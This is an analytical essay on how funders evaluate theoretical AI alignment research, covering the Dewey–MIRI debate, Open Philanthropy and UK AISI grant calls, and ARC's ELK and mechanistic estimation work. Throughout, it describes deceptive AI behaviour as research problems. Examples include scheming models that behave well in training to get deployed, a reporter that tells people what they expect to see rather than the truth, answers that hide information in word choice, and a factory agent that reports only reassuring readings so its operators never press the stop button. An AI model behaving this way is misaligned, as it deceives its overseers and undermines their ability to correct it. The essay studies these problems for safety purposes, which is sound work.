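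Dewey took the small number of advocates among AI researchers as further evidence against the theory. He did not make the same inference about MIRI's decision theory, which few professional philosophers had taken up. He was fairly sure it was a significant step forward in philosophy, and he attributed the philosophers' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not excuse AI researchers' lack of interest in the same way. For the decision theory he relied on a few specialists who had studied it seriously, but he had no such group for the rest of the theory. AI researchers had also taken up other MIRI topics, including corrigibility, so MIRI's isolation could not easily explain all of their lack of interest.

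Because of these doubts, Dewey put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, assuming that hardly anyone did other alignment research. He then lowered this to about 10% because he found it more promising to train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, the theory would add little. Dewey drew on Paul Christiano's argument that such a system needs only a rough idea of what people want, because even a rough idea would lead it to ask its users what to do and not to manipulate them.

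A 10% chance of significant help does not obviously rule out funding, and Dewey was keen to support at least some of the work, partly because few other funders would. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the theory mattered more than it seemed to, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. He also gave a lot of weight to the optimism of MIRI's researchers, whom he respected, and thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. Some of his 10% estimate therefore rested on trust in particular people, and a funder who did not know them would have had less reason to go that high.

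### The replies

Soares thought the summary was decent but weakened its third premise. He worried about early design choices that look small but make the finished system extremely hard to align, and he did not expect trivial bugs to be fatal. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice still causes security holes. Soares thought a serious flaw would most likely either keep the system from working or leave its developers aware that it was misaligned but unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

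This version is easier to believe, but it makes the theory less urgent, because developers who can see that something is wrong may look for the missing theory then. Dewey had similarly argued that early failures would probably show whether people needed this kind of understanding. He granted that some failures would give no warning, because a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop behaving well.

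Dewey saw a lack of precedents, but Soares thought he had chosen the wrong comparison in AIXI, which had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field was already using. Soares preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. Machine learning researchers find Bayesian justifications useful when they design methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. Another commenter gave the example of temporal logic in software. Programs that run several processes on the same data often fail because two processes change the data at once or each waits forever for the other. Engineers can use temporal logic to state exactly what they want, for example that a process which needs a resource will eventually get it. The logic leaves out most of what matters about the program,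 such as its speed and user interface, but it still helps engineers avoid these errors.

These are probably the strongest replies because they require less of the theory, which can be useful without describing a whole neural network. However, people remember Shannon and Bayes because their theories succeeded. A funder would also need to know how many foundational theories seemed equally deep at the start but produced nothing useful, and neither Soares nor Dewey had a figure for that.

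Other commenters questioned the comparison with learning from people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it in public. Christiano answered that he was already writing code for it, which made it easier to criticise, and that MIRI would face many of the same problems. Another commenter thought the choice depended on how suddenly advanced AI arrives. Gradual progress would let developers test and correct their systems, but with a sudden arrival they might get only one attempt and would need to have understood the basics beforehand.

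### Three strengths of the requirement

Soares defended research on logical uncertainty by arguing that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must cope with uncertainty about the consequences of what it already knows, and that people will need to understand how it does so. His defense did not cite a fault in any existing network. It offers a path from theory to machine learning, but a different kind from the applications to current systems that Dewey asked for.

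A funder can ask for an experiment now, for an explanation of how the theory would apply to current models, or only for an argument that the result holds for any capable system. The table applies each demand to proposal B, an invented example in which a mathematician tries to define what it means to accept correction.

| Requirement | What the mathematician would have to offer | What could go wrong |
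|---|---|---|
| An experiment now | A test of whether small language models that fit her definition accept correction in new situations | The definition may concern abilities that small models lack, so the test measures something else |
| A stated route to current models | An account of which training method could use the definition, and what someone would have to discover first | A plausible route is easy to write, and nobody may ever follow it |
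| An argument that it holds for any capable system | Reasons why anything that pursues goals over time may gain by resisting correction, whatever its design | The argument may assume something that real systems don't satisfy |

The argument from generality takes the least work to make, but it can be the hardest to judge. Results about "any" agent often cover a narrower class, as the impossibility theorem on corrigibility did. Reviewers don't need an experiment to look for the assumptions that narrow a result, but they do need to know both the mathematics and a fair amount about AI.

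### Open Philanthropy's calls in 2021 and 2025

*Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), posted in October 2021, called for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. It had four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the feedback people give models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and making models truthful and honest. When Open Philanthropy asked for comments on an earlier draft, it warned that it was unlikely to add or remove directions at that stage.

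The subject of the call already largely determined which research was relevant. Open Philanthropy was considering scenarios in which advanced AI consists of large neural networks, and its advisers had doubted MIRI's theory most in that case.

Experimenters still had to give a theory of change, explaining how a good outcome would help prevent one of the failures that worried Open Philanthropy or otherwise make it less likely that AI systems take power from people. One of these failures was a system that behaves well in training so that its developers will deploy it. Applicants could request up to $1 million for up to two years. Open Philanthropy expected them to write mostly about their planned steps and hoped-for results, but said it would examine the explanation of impact critically.

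One of the four directions, truthful and honest AI, was fairly clearly open to conceptual work. Applicants could propose definitions and concepts if they were useful for machine learning research. A philosopher with a better definition of honesty for language models could have applied, but our mathematician would have struggled to fit her work on agents into any of the four directions.

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports a total of $16.6 million awarded. This was only one call, and the same funder supported ARC's theoretical work later that year, so the call's wording doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding theory.

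The next large call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), was more open to theoretical work. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, two of them under the heading "Trust from first principles". It argued that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because they have validated theories of how these machines work, and it wanted something similar for AI.

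One of the two areas was estimating how often a model will do something very rare and very bad. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses. A million random tests will almost certainly miss it, so researchers hope to estimate the probability from the network's internal activity instead. In its detailed guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) named this one of its favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. It preferred projects that begin with events common enough to count in random tests, so that researchers can compare their estimates with the true rate. This is a sensible way to test a theory before relying on it, although a method that works for events that happen once in ten thousand uses may still fail for those that happen once in a billion.

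The other area was the theory of inductive biases, the tendencies in training that lead a network to learn one solution when several fit the data. For example, a theorist might ask whether training tends to produce a model that schemes, meaning it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. To be eligible for Open Philanthropy's funding, theorists had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions, verify that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims, and produce results that could feasibly apply to systems like language models. Open Philanthropy also preferred that researchers test their ideas in toy models first and in real language models as early as possible.

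Open Philanthropy said it makes more sense to answer questions about today's models by experiment than by mathematics when possible. It made an exception for questions that experiments alone cannot settle, such as how a model behaves on every possible input.

The work closest to MIRI's came under a third area, conceptual clarity about risks from AI. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund foundational research on what agents are and how to identify them, but said it would set a high bar and that applicants with a choice should pick something else. It thought the topic had attracted more intellectual interest than its tractability justified, and that its own staff might "lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

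Only the first of these reasons is about the research. Open Philanthropy gave the same warning about designing more transparent neural networks, where applicants had to build a working language model, so the dagger was not reserved for theory. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the main call that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew.

Open Philanthropy put less emphasis on experiments for research on agency than for the theory of inductive biases. For agency research, it preferred a connection with experiments but required only deep engagement with earlier work and a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult problems. The funder seems to have relied more on the person when the research was more abstract.

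Open Philanthropy tried another method for what it called moonshots, entirely new agendas for aligning systems far more intelligent than people. Applicants had to explain how their agenda would deal with scheming and argue that its central problems were tractable, with some chance of real-world feedback. Open Philanthropy expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, mainly to let people develop a full proposal and discuss it with advisers. Such a grant is a fairly cheap way to find out whether a theorist with a promising idea but only a vague account of where it leads can develop a better one.

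### The UK Alignment Project

UK AISI started with theory. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory and cryptography first among the research areas, then computational complexity, economics and game theory. Interpretability and benchmarks come much later, and empirical investigations later still. UK AISI said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

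None of UK AISI's five screening criteria requires an experiment, but one, "actionable", requires a path to real systems. *How to apply* (2025) explains it as having tangible outputs and a pathway by which they could affect real applications, policy or the development of safe AI. Our mathematician's tangible output would be a paper containing a definition and a proof. To meet the requirement at this middle strength, she would have to state a route by saying who could use the paper and for what.

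According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so most rejections came at the first stage. AISI's guidance planned for a week between the deadline for short expressions of interest and the first results. Assessors who kept to that timetable could have checked whether a theorist described a plausible route from theory to machine learning systems, but they would have had little time to work out whether the route was sound.

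Applicants received help only after they were shortlisted. Each then had four weeks to develop the full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by UK AISI. AISI staff also worked with applicants on their theory of change, plans and budgets. This makes sense for a fund that wants mathematicians and economists who are new to alignment, because they may have a useful result without knowing which problem it applies to.

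The drawback is that the final theory of change is weaker evidence of the applicant's own judgement, because someone at UK AISI helped to shape it. AISI had a panel independent of the sponsors assess the full proposals, which should have kept sponsors from approving their own projects. The panel would still have found it hard to tell who came up with the route from theory to machine learning systems.

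The funded projects differ widely in how they connect to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford already combines theory with an experiment. They study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach with today's optimisers, so Silverstein and a colleague designed one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. UK AISI reports that the project will test it at meaningful scale and examine whether this predictability lets people steer training towards aligned solutions.

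Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT work on the economics of rules, incentives and information. Their project will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They will also study what they call memory design, which relies on developers being able to choose what an AI system remembers or forgets, as nobody can with a human employee. UK AISI expects the work to give developers and policymakers principled tools for governing AI behaviour. The project therefore has a stated path to machine learning systems, since developers can already control what a system remembers, but someone would have to turn the theory into a design.

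Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford seems to be the most general. It will formulate a mathematical model of how a training process can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. If the model covers training processes in general, its relevance will depend on whether its assumptions hold for the processes developers use. AISI was evidently willing to fund work this far from a product.

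It is too early to know whether any of these links will hold, because the first awards date from February 2026. DSIT said then that a second round would open in the summer, but by mid-August applications were closed and UK AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes instead. So there is no second set of awards to show whether AISI changed its view of theory.

### Which estimate decides the ranking

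A funder can roughly compare proposals by multiplying three things: the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that a successful result applies to the systems that pose the danger, and the benefit if it applies. Suppose two theory projects cost the same. One, the network project, studies how training shapes language models. The other, the agent project, looks for a theorem about anything that pursues goals. All the numbers in this example are invented.

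| | Chance of success | Chance that it applies | Benefit if it does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network project | 30% | 50% | 100 | 15 |
| Agent project | 10% | 20% | 500 | 10 |

The funder prefers the network project. Doubling any of the agent project's three numbers would raise its value to 20 and reverse the ranking, so the importance of refining each estimate depends on how uncertain it is. Suppose mathematicians who have read the agent proposal put its chance of success between 8% and 14%. The project's value then lies between 8 and 14, and the network project ranks higher throughout that range. Suppose also that informed people put the chance that the theorem applies anywhere from 2% to 60%. Across that range, the agent project's value lies between 1 and 30, and it ranks higher whenever the chance is above 30%. Another opinion on the mathematics would therefore be much less useful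 to this funder than a better estimate of whether the theorem applies.

The disagreement between Dewey and MIRI was similar. They agreed on most of the flaws in existing theories, but Dewey gave mature theory a 10% chance of being very helpful, while MIRI thought a catastrophe very likely without significant progress on it. (Dewey was not sure how much of the gap came from applicability and how much from his greater hopes for other approaches.)

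The estimated benefit can also change the result. If an enthusiast persuades the funder that the agent project is worth 5,000 instead of 500, the project wins as long as its theory has more than a 3% chance of applying. Almost any theory about superhuman AI could pass with an estimate that large, so a funder who accepts very large estimates has more reason to ask for evidence that the theory will apply.

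An experiment can supply evidence that a theory applies to future systems. Suppose the agent theory makes a prediction about current language models that has a 60% chance of coming true if the theory applies to the dangerous systems of the future, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Starting from a 20% chance that the theory applies, a successful test raises the chance to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 43%. The agent project's value then rises to about 21, which puts it ahead of the network project. A failed test lowers the chance to about 11%. Dewey similarly wrote that attempts to use such theories on real AI systems were most likely to make him more optimistic. In the comments, he suggested AlphaGo as a candidate. The Go program had to judge positions without calculating every continuation, which is a kind of logical uncertainty, and perhaps MIRI's theory could show how such a system might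 fail.

The test is only useful if current models resemble the dangerous ones enough. If they don't, the prediction may be as likely to come true whether or not the theory applies later, and the funder stays at 20% whatever the result. Much of Dewey's remaining confidence in MIRI's theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the AI of 2017. He said he did not know how to get much evidence about that case.

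Developments so far support his side of the argument. The models that worried Open Philanthropy in 2025 were still neural networks, so a theorist who had insisted on studying networks in 2017 would have chosen well. The funder also thought that progress in understanding agency had been extremely difficult and disconnected from real AI systems, though it granted that this was partly because the research concerned systems that didn't exist yet. Without some contact with real models, a theorist can spend years on an assumption that an engineer could have quickly refuted.

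But methods can depend on features of current systems that later systems lack. Open Philanthropy itself argued in the 2025 call that most of the techniques that might make early advanced AI safe rely on the AI being unable to completely outsmart people and not pursuing long-term aims. It was far from confident that any existing technique would still work on systems well beyond human level, and thought that finding one that would work would require fundamental research. A successful test on a current model would not show that a method works on those later systems, because the current model is not capable enough to defeat it.

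In 2021 Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants could use GPT-2 and GPT-J. By 2025 it was asking whether models might hide information in the long chains of reasoning they write out. A theory of how training shapes neural networks could cover both kinds of model, but one tied to how a 2021 model produced its answers would probably have needed new work.

Requiring an experiment now therefore suits the network project much better than the agent project. The network theorist makes claims about existing systems, and if those claims fail on real models, the theory is wrong. If the agent theorist has no prediction to test, a funder who insists on an experiment will reject her without learning whether her theorem applies. The funder would learn more by asking which properties a system must have for the theorem to hold, and whether people who build AI expect future systems to have them.

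## What counts as progress before there is a solution

A funder who supports a theorist without asking for an experiment must still decide, often after a year, whether to continue. The main problem will probably be unsolved, but the theorist may have an intermediate output, such as a precise problem statement, a definition, a theorem, an impossibility result, a counterexample, a testable prediction or a documented failure. ARC's work since 2021 has involved all of these and gives a fairly good idea of what each is worth.

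### A problem that strangers can work on

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI system that runs a high-security vault with a diamond inside. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking one. The danger is that a plan could replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the video would still look perfect. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somewhere have computed that the camera would stop showing the real room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report facts like this.

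An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree in simple cases because the person is right. In hard cases, where the video can mislead a person, the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe even if it is gone.

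Other researchers had described similar problems for about a decade. ARC saw its main contribution as a list of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems difficult and important. A funder can test a problem statement by seeing whether people outside the group that wrote it can work on it, and many people outside ARC worked on this one.

A problem can become precise by becoming narrower. Christiano and his co-authors considered only straightforward questions, where the system's answer would be plainly wrong, and left out borderline and deeply confusing cases. They argued that solving the narrow version might be enough to deploy AI safely. Funders need to assess that argument separately, because an outside researcher can make progress on the narrow problem even if the argument is wrong.

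### Building counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues described their research method as a game between a builder and a breaker, which one person can play alone:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that situation.
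4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's situation is inconsistent, or that training would find the honest reporter after all. If this fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what really happened and can label the video correctly. If the operator exploits a flaw in the camera's software that an observer hasn't thought of, the observer will notice nothing, so a reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong and training penalises it. The breaker then describes a reporter that copies a much more thorough observer, who checks for every flaw a person could think of. This reporter does well in training but fails when the AI system exploits a flaw that depends on physics no person understands.

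The builder can respond by giving people AI assistants to improve their understanding. The breaker can answer that discovering some facts may take less computation by training a neural network than by any process people can follow. With the same amount of computation, the vault's system could then still use facts that the people and their assistants haven't discovered.

A counterexample can be unlikely as long as it is possible. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case because they feared that one suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. They also found it quicker to think through simple imagined cases than to wait for experiments.

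By this standard, one good counterexample is enough to reject an approach, but it is much weaker evidence against the approach for a funder who would be happy with a method that usually works. Christiano and colleagues thought that even some of the simplest approaches would probably play a role in a practical attempt at alignment. A grantee who reports ruling out five approaches may have shown only that none of them is a complete solution.

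### The prize contest

In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered other people $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that did not have to solve ELK. A proposal could win $5,000 by surviving every counterexample ARC had listed, even if a new one broke it. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

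ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent 30 proposals and that eight of them shared $70,000, but it lists only seven winners, whose awards add up to the full $70,000. ARC's final count was 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and none came close to the $50,000 maximum.

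Three groups of proposals show how ARC decided between a prize and an honourable mention.

| Proposal | How a bad reporter gets around it | Award for the best entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes | It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers, and picks one of the worlds that fit the video | Honourable mention, because ARC had already listed this counterexample |
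| Reward reporters whose answers help another AI with some task | It hides extra information for the other AI in its choice of words | Honourable mention, because ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this |
| Do the same, but remove choices of wording and check that the answers are consistent | It hides the information in details that nobody can observe | Prize, because ARC had to make a further pessimistic assumption |

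The prize-winning proposals in the last row still failed. They won because they forced ARC to assume something more about the world, which is a sensible measure of progress when nobody has a solution. Deciding whether an assumption is really new still takes judgement. ARC said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. One entrant objected that the counterexample didn't apply to his proposal, and ARC's respondent conceded that he might have misunderstood the proposal and asked for a more precise description.

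ARC found some new tricks and counterexamples among the 197 entries, but it had already considered most of the general approaches. This makes it less likely that ARC had overlooked an easy solution. But the entrants had all read the same report, which gave examples of promising strategies, so they were more likely to repeat ARC's ideas than people working independently would have been.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy also entered. ARC would have given him $15,000 if he had not been on its board. Few funders can contribute good work to their grantee's research, and one who can depends less on what the grantee reports.

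In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues at ARC also expected significant progress on ELK within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. This is a poor milestone because each new counterexample makes the difficulty a little clearer, so even a year of failures could count as success. After the contest, Mark Xu estimated about a one in three chance of a full worst-case solution. Someone could at least recognise such a solution, but his estimate has no date.

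### From ELK to explanations

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* took another approach to the diamond example. If researchers could explain why the predictor normally expects the camera to show a diamond, they might notice when it expects one for a different reason, such as a fake picture. This would require a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a network's behaviour through its internal structure rather than by generalising from examples of its outputs.

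Finding such explanations is now ARC's main aim. Christiano returned as its executive director in 2026 and set out a plan to explain a powerful network's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, and then train the network to make the predictions better. He described this as the most promising single backup in case existing methods fail, and gave a 20–30% chance that they break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

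One of the plan's two bets is that every regular pattern in a computation has a good explanation. For example, someone who simulates billiard balls might expect them to spread evenly over the table but find that they gather on one side. Christiano argued that people have nearly always been able to explain such patterns eventually. He thought the same was very likely true of neural networks, although nobody can currently predict from a language model's internal workings how many simple math problems it will solve.

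The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. Training finds behaviours by making many small adjustments to a network, and ARC hopes that a similar process can find explanations. Christiano gave this less than an even chance. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had earlier treated finding explanations as a search problem, in which a computer could easily score candidates once researchers had a way to verify an explanation and a formal definition of one, which ARC does not yet have.

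### A definition, a theorem and a prediction

For a long time ARC had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress", according to its *Competing with sampling*. In 2025 it adopted sampling as its benchmark. Sampling is the usual way to estimate how often a network does something: run it on many random inputs and count. ARC wants to do at least as well by analysing the network's structure.

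Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The disaster has a chance of 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ random runs. Someone who knows the failures are independent can estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. In the first version, an estimator receives a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and an explanation that is not much longer than the weights. For any number of runs *N*, it has to meet three conditions:

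1. It takes no longer than *N* runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is at most Var/*N*, where Var is the variance of the network's output. This is the error one would expect from averaging *N* random runs.
3. It is mechanistic.

ARC noticed that this definition had a trivial solution, because the "explanation" could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it out. ARC then split the network's input into two parts. The estimator now has to give the average output for a randomly chosen value of one part, and a short explanation is too short to contain a separate answer for every value. This is progress on the definition, and a funder can see it by following the failed test case and checking that the new version handles it.

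The third condition is harder to assess because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though it does have test cases. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and the explanation gives no reason to expect anything but an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone who relies on sampling would conclude that the average is 1. ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator should answer about 0.0001, counting the 100 tested outputs as 1 and still estimating an average of 0 for the rest, because it has found no structural reason for the other outputs to be similar.

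ARC said its opinions about such cases were strong enough to guide its research. But without the third condition, ordinary sampling would satisfy the definition, so the principle depends on a word that only ARC's researchers can confidently apply. A funder may be unable to tell whether a new method qualifies under a definition, even if it settles every test case its inventors thought of.

The benchmark did lead to a theorem about wide networks with random weights. ARC reported a proof sketch in 2025 and published the result in 2026. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds into the next. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the averages, variances and more complicated correlations for each layer in turn, without running the network. ARC proved that, for a fixed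 number of layers and a suitably demanding accuracy target, this is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

The theorem guarantees an advantage for wide enough networks but does not specify how wide they must be. ARC therefore tested the method on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide. It beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same error. In some cases it also estimated, to within 30%, the probability of events about a hundred times rarer than sampling could detect with similar computing. These results are better evidence than the theorem alone because sampling could easily have done better in the tests.

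Both results are about untrained networks with random weights. The method gets worse as layers are added, and it often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised it for the hardware. ARC compared the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expected trained networks to be much harder. A funder who saw only the hundredfold reduction in computation could easily overestimate how close ARC is to analysing a language model.

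### Impossibility results and documented failures

An impossibility result can be valuable even if it depends on an unproven assumption. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling any program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the scrambled code except what it does with each input. In a personal overview that ARC published in 2026, one of its researchers explained that if someone could scramble a network's weights like this, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

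ARC had used the same idea against some contest entries, which tried to recognise a human simulator by its similarity to other models of human behaviour. A scrambled simulator would not look similar. If the cryptographers are right, researchers don't need to look for a method that always works on finished networks. But these arguments don't show that ordinary training ever scrambles a network this way. A funder would be wrong to take them as proof that studying finished networks is useless, just as it would be wrong to take an ELK counterexample as proof that a method never works.

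Documented failures are rarer because grantees have little reason to publish them. David Matolcsi worked at ARC for just over a year before writing *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which explains why he became sceptical of the research. ARC recommended the series to readers who wanted to understand objections to its plans. Outsiders rarely get such a detailed account from someone who tried to make an approach work, and ARC's willingness to publicise it makes its other reports more credible.

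A failure report can quickly go out of date, though. The 2026 overview noted that Matolcsi wrote before much of what ARC now considers central. This may be a fair reply, but a group that keeps changing its agenda can give it to every critic. A funder should ask whether the new agenda removes the old obstacle or only postpones it. The overview admitted that ARC still did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe a trained network's structure in a form its estimators could use, and the researcher wrote that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". He also said that ARC had mostly put off pursuing its original hope of detecting when a network does well for the wrong reasons, and that he could not explain how this would work.

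### Christiano's estimates as a milestone

Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. That would require finding explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently, extending the method to networks trained on real-world data, and answering questions about their behaviour that can't be answered by sampling. He thought success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the chance of failure and for smaller benefits, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

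He also wrote that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is pursuing a specific and falsifiable technical bet. This is unusually fast feedback for a theoretical programme. But he did not say how large a "significant probability" is, which affects how much a funder could learn from a year without bad news.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that a doomed programme has a 40% chance of visibly failing within a year, and that a programme which will succeed never looks doomed. Starting from Christiano's 10%, a year without visible failure raises the chance of success to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.54), or about 16%. If the 40% were 80% instead, the same year would raise it to about 36%. Success would still be unlikely in both cases, although a clear failure would save the funder several years of grants.

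Someone also has to decide whether the research has failed. Christiano runs ARC and gave his estimates while recruiting for it. His 10% is modest, but he would still find it easier than an outsider to see a setback as a reason to try another version of the idea. A funder could reduce this problem by agreeing with ARC in advance on a few results that should be possible if the bet is right. For example, ARC had already made substantial progress on estimating the average output of a two-layer network whose second layer has been trained. A funder could ask for a method that matches sampling on such networks by a set date, then for one that works when both layers are trained. If ARC missed both targets and could not explain why, that would count against the second bet in particular.

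This is a milestone, but it depends on the benchmark ARC adopted in 2025, which lets anyone compare an estimate with the result of sampling. Most conceptual projects could not use a similar benchmark because they have no rival method to beat. For example, a mathematician trying to define what it means to accept correction has no equivalent of sampling to compare against. These projects may still be able to follow ARC in naming in advance the result that would make them give up.

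### Proofs written by AI

A theorem used to be good evidence that someone had worked hard and understood the subject, but it is becoming weaker evidence as AI models learn to do mathematical research. Resolution cited the recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture as a dramatic example of what frontier models can do. Paul Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in the plane grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

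Resolution wants to use such models for alignment research. Automated researchers will produce many ideas, most of them bad, and Resolution expects theory to be the better filter for deciding which directions to pursue. Its claim that a proof is worth a thousand experiments was about this plan, and it added that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds.

Proof-checking software can verify every step of a formal proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it. But as with the corrigibility theorems, someone has to judge whether the formal statement captures the problem people care about. This was easy for the Erdős conjecture because mathematicians had agreed on the question long before an AI answered it, whereas alignment researchers are often still choosing the question.

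ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle had two formal conditions and also used the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. If a researcher had given an automated prover only the formal conditions, it could have returned a valid proof in which the explanation contains the answer. The software would have accepted the proof, but nobody would have learned anything about neural networks. An automated system that searches for any valid proof may be especially good at finding such loopholes.

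Whether proofs are the better filter therefore depends on what is usually wrong with the candidates. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 theorems, of which 50 are useful. The others have either an invalid argument or a definition that misses the problem. Proof checking removes every theorem with an invalid argument and keeps the rest. An experiment removes 80% of the theorems with either fault, but also 20% of the useful ones.

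| Share of remaining theorems that are useful | After proof checking | After experiments | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 invalid arguments, 50 bad definitions | 50% | 17% | 80% |
| 500 invalid arguments, 450 bad definitions | 10% | 17% | 31% |

Proof checking does much better than the alternative when most of the mistakes are in the arguments, but it does worse when nearly half the theorems rest on bad definitions. Resolution plans to combine theory and experiments, partly because they catch different mistakes.

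The claim about pseudo-proofs is weaker. Resolution expects its models to do mostly informal mathematics, which proof-checking software can't verify. People would have to check the arguments, and in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review one expert found errors in a MIRI proof that another had missed. Resolution acknowledged that language models make mistakes, some of which will be very hard to catch, particularly in work that relies on research taste.

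The number of theorems in a progress report is becoming a worse measure of progress, because a grantee with a good AI model may soon be able to prove twenty consequences of a bad definition in an afternoon. The grantee could also speed up conceptual work by asking the model to look for trivial ways to satisfy a definition before spending months on it. A funder would probably learn more from a list of the definitions rejected this way, with the reasons, than from the twenty theorems.

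### Renewing a grant that produced a counterexample

Suppose a funder gave the mathematician in invented proposal B her $120,000 to define what it means for an agent to accept correction. After a year she has no theorem, but she has a survey of existing definitions, a draft definition of her own and a counterexample to it. She asks for another year.

A researcher drafts a definition under which an agent accepts correction if it leaves its stop button working and never sends its operators a false message. Her counterexample is an agent that runs a factory. Each day it takes ten readings but has room to report only three, and it always chooses the three most reassuring. Every message is true and the button works, but the operators never see a reason to press it. She points out that the agent would pass any test that examines one message at a time and accepts the true ones, so the counterexample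 rules out every definition that checks messages only in this way.

The funder asks two referees to check the counterexample, which takes them a day each, much less than a long proof would. They agree that the argument is valid. One notes that the general worry is old, since Soares and Fallenstein had already doubted that any technical definition of manipulation would hold up. Neither referee has seen this particular argument, and one knows of two research groups that were planning to use message-by-message tests. If each group would have spent three months on the tests at $10,000 a month, the counterexample has saved them $60,000 of work, half the cost of the grant.

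The funder also wants to know whether she is likely to succeed. Suppose it initially gave her a 30% chance of being on a promising track. It thinks that a researcher on such a track has a 40% chance of ruling out a whole family of definitions in a year, while one who is stuck has a 10% chance. Her result then raises the funder's estimate to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.07), or about 63%. If the counterexample had defeated only her own draft, it would have been much weaker evidence, because people who are stuck also find faults in their drafts. If the chance of finding such a fault were 60% for a researcher on a promising track and 50% for one who is stuck, the estimate would rise from 30% to only about 34%.

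The lack of a theorem should not count heavily against her here. She could probably have proved early in the year that some simple agent satisfies her draft definition. That would have made her report look better, but the factory agent would have satisfied the definition too.

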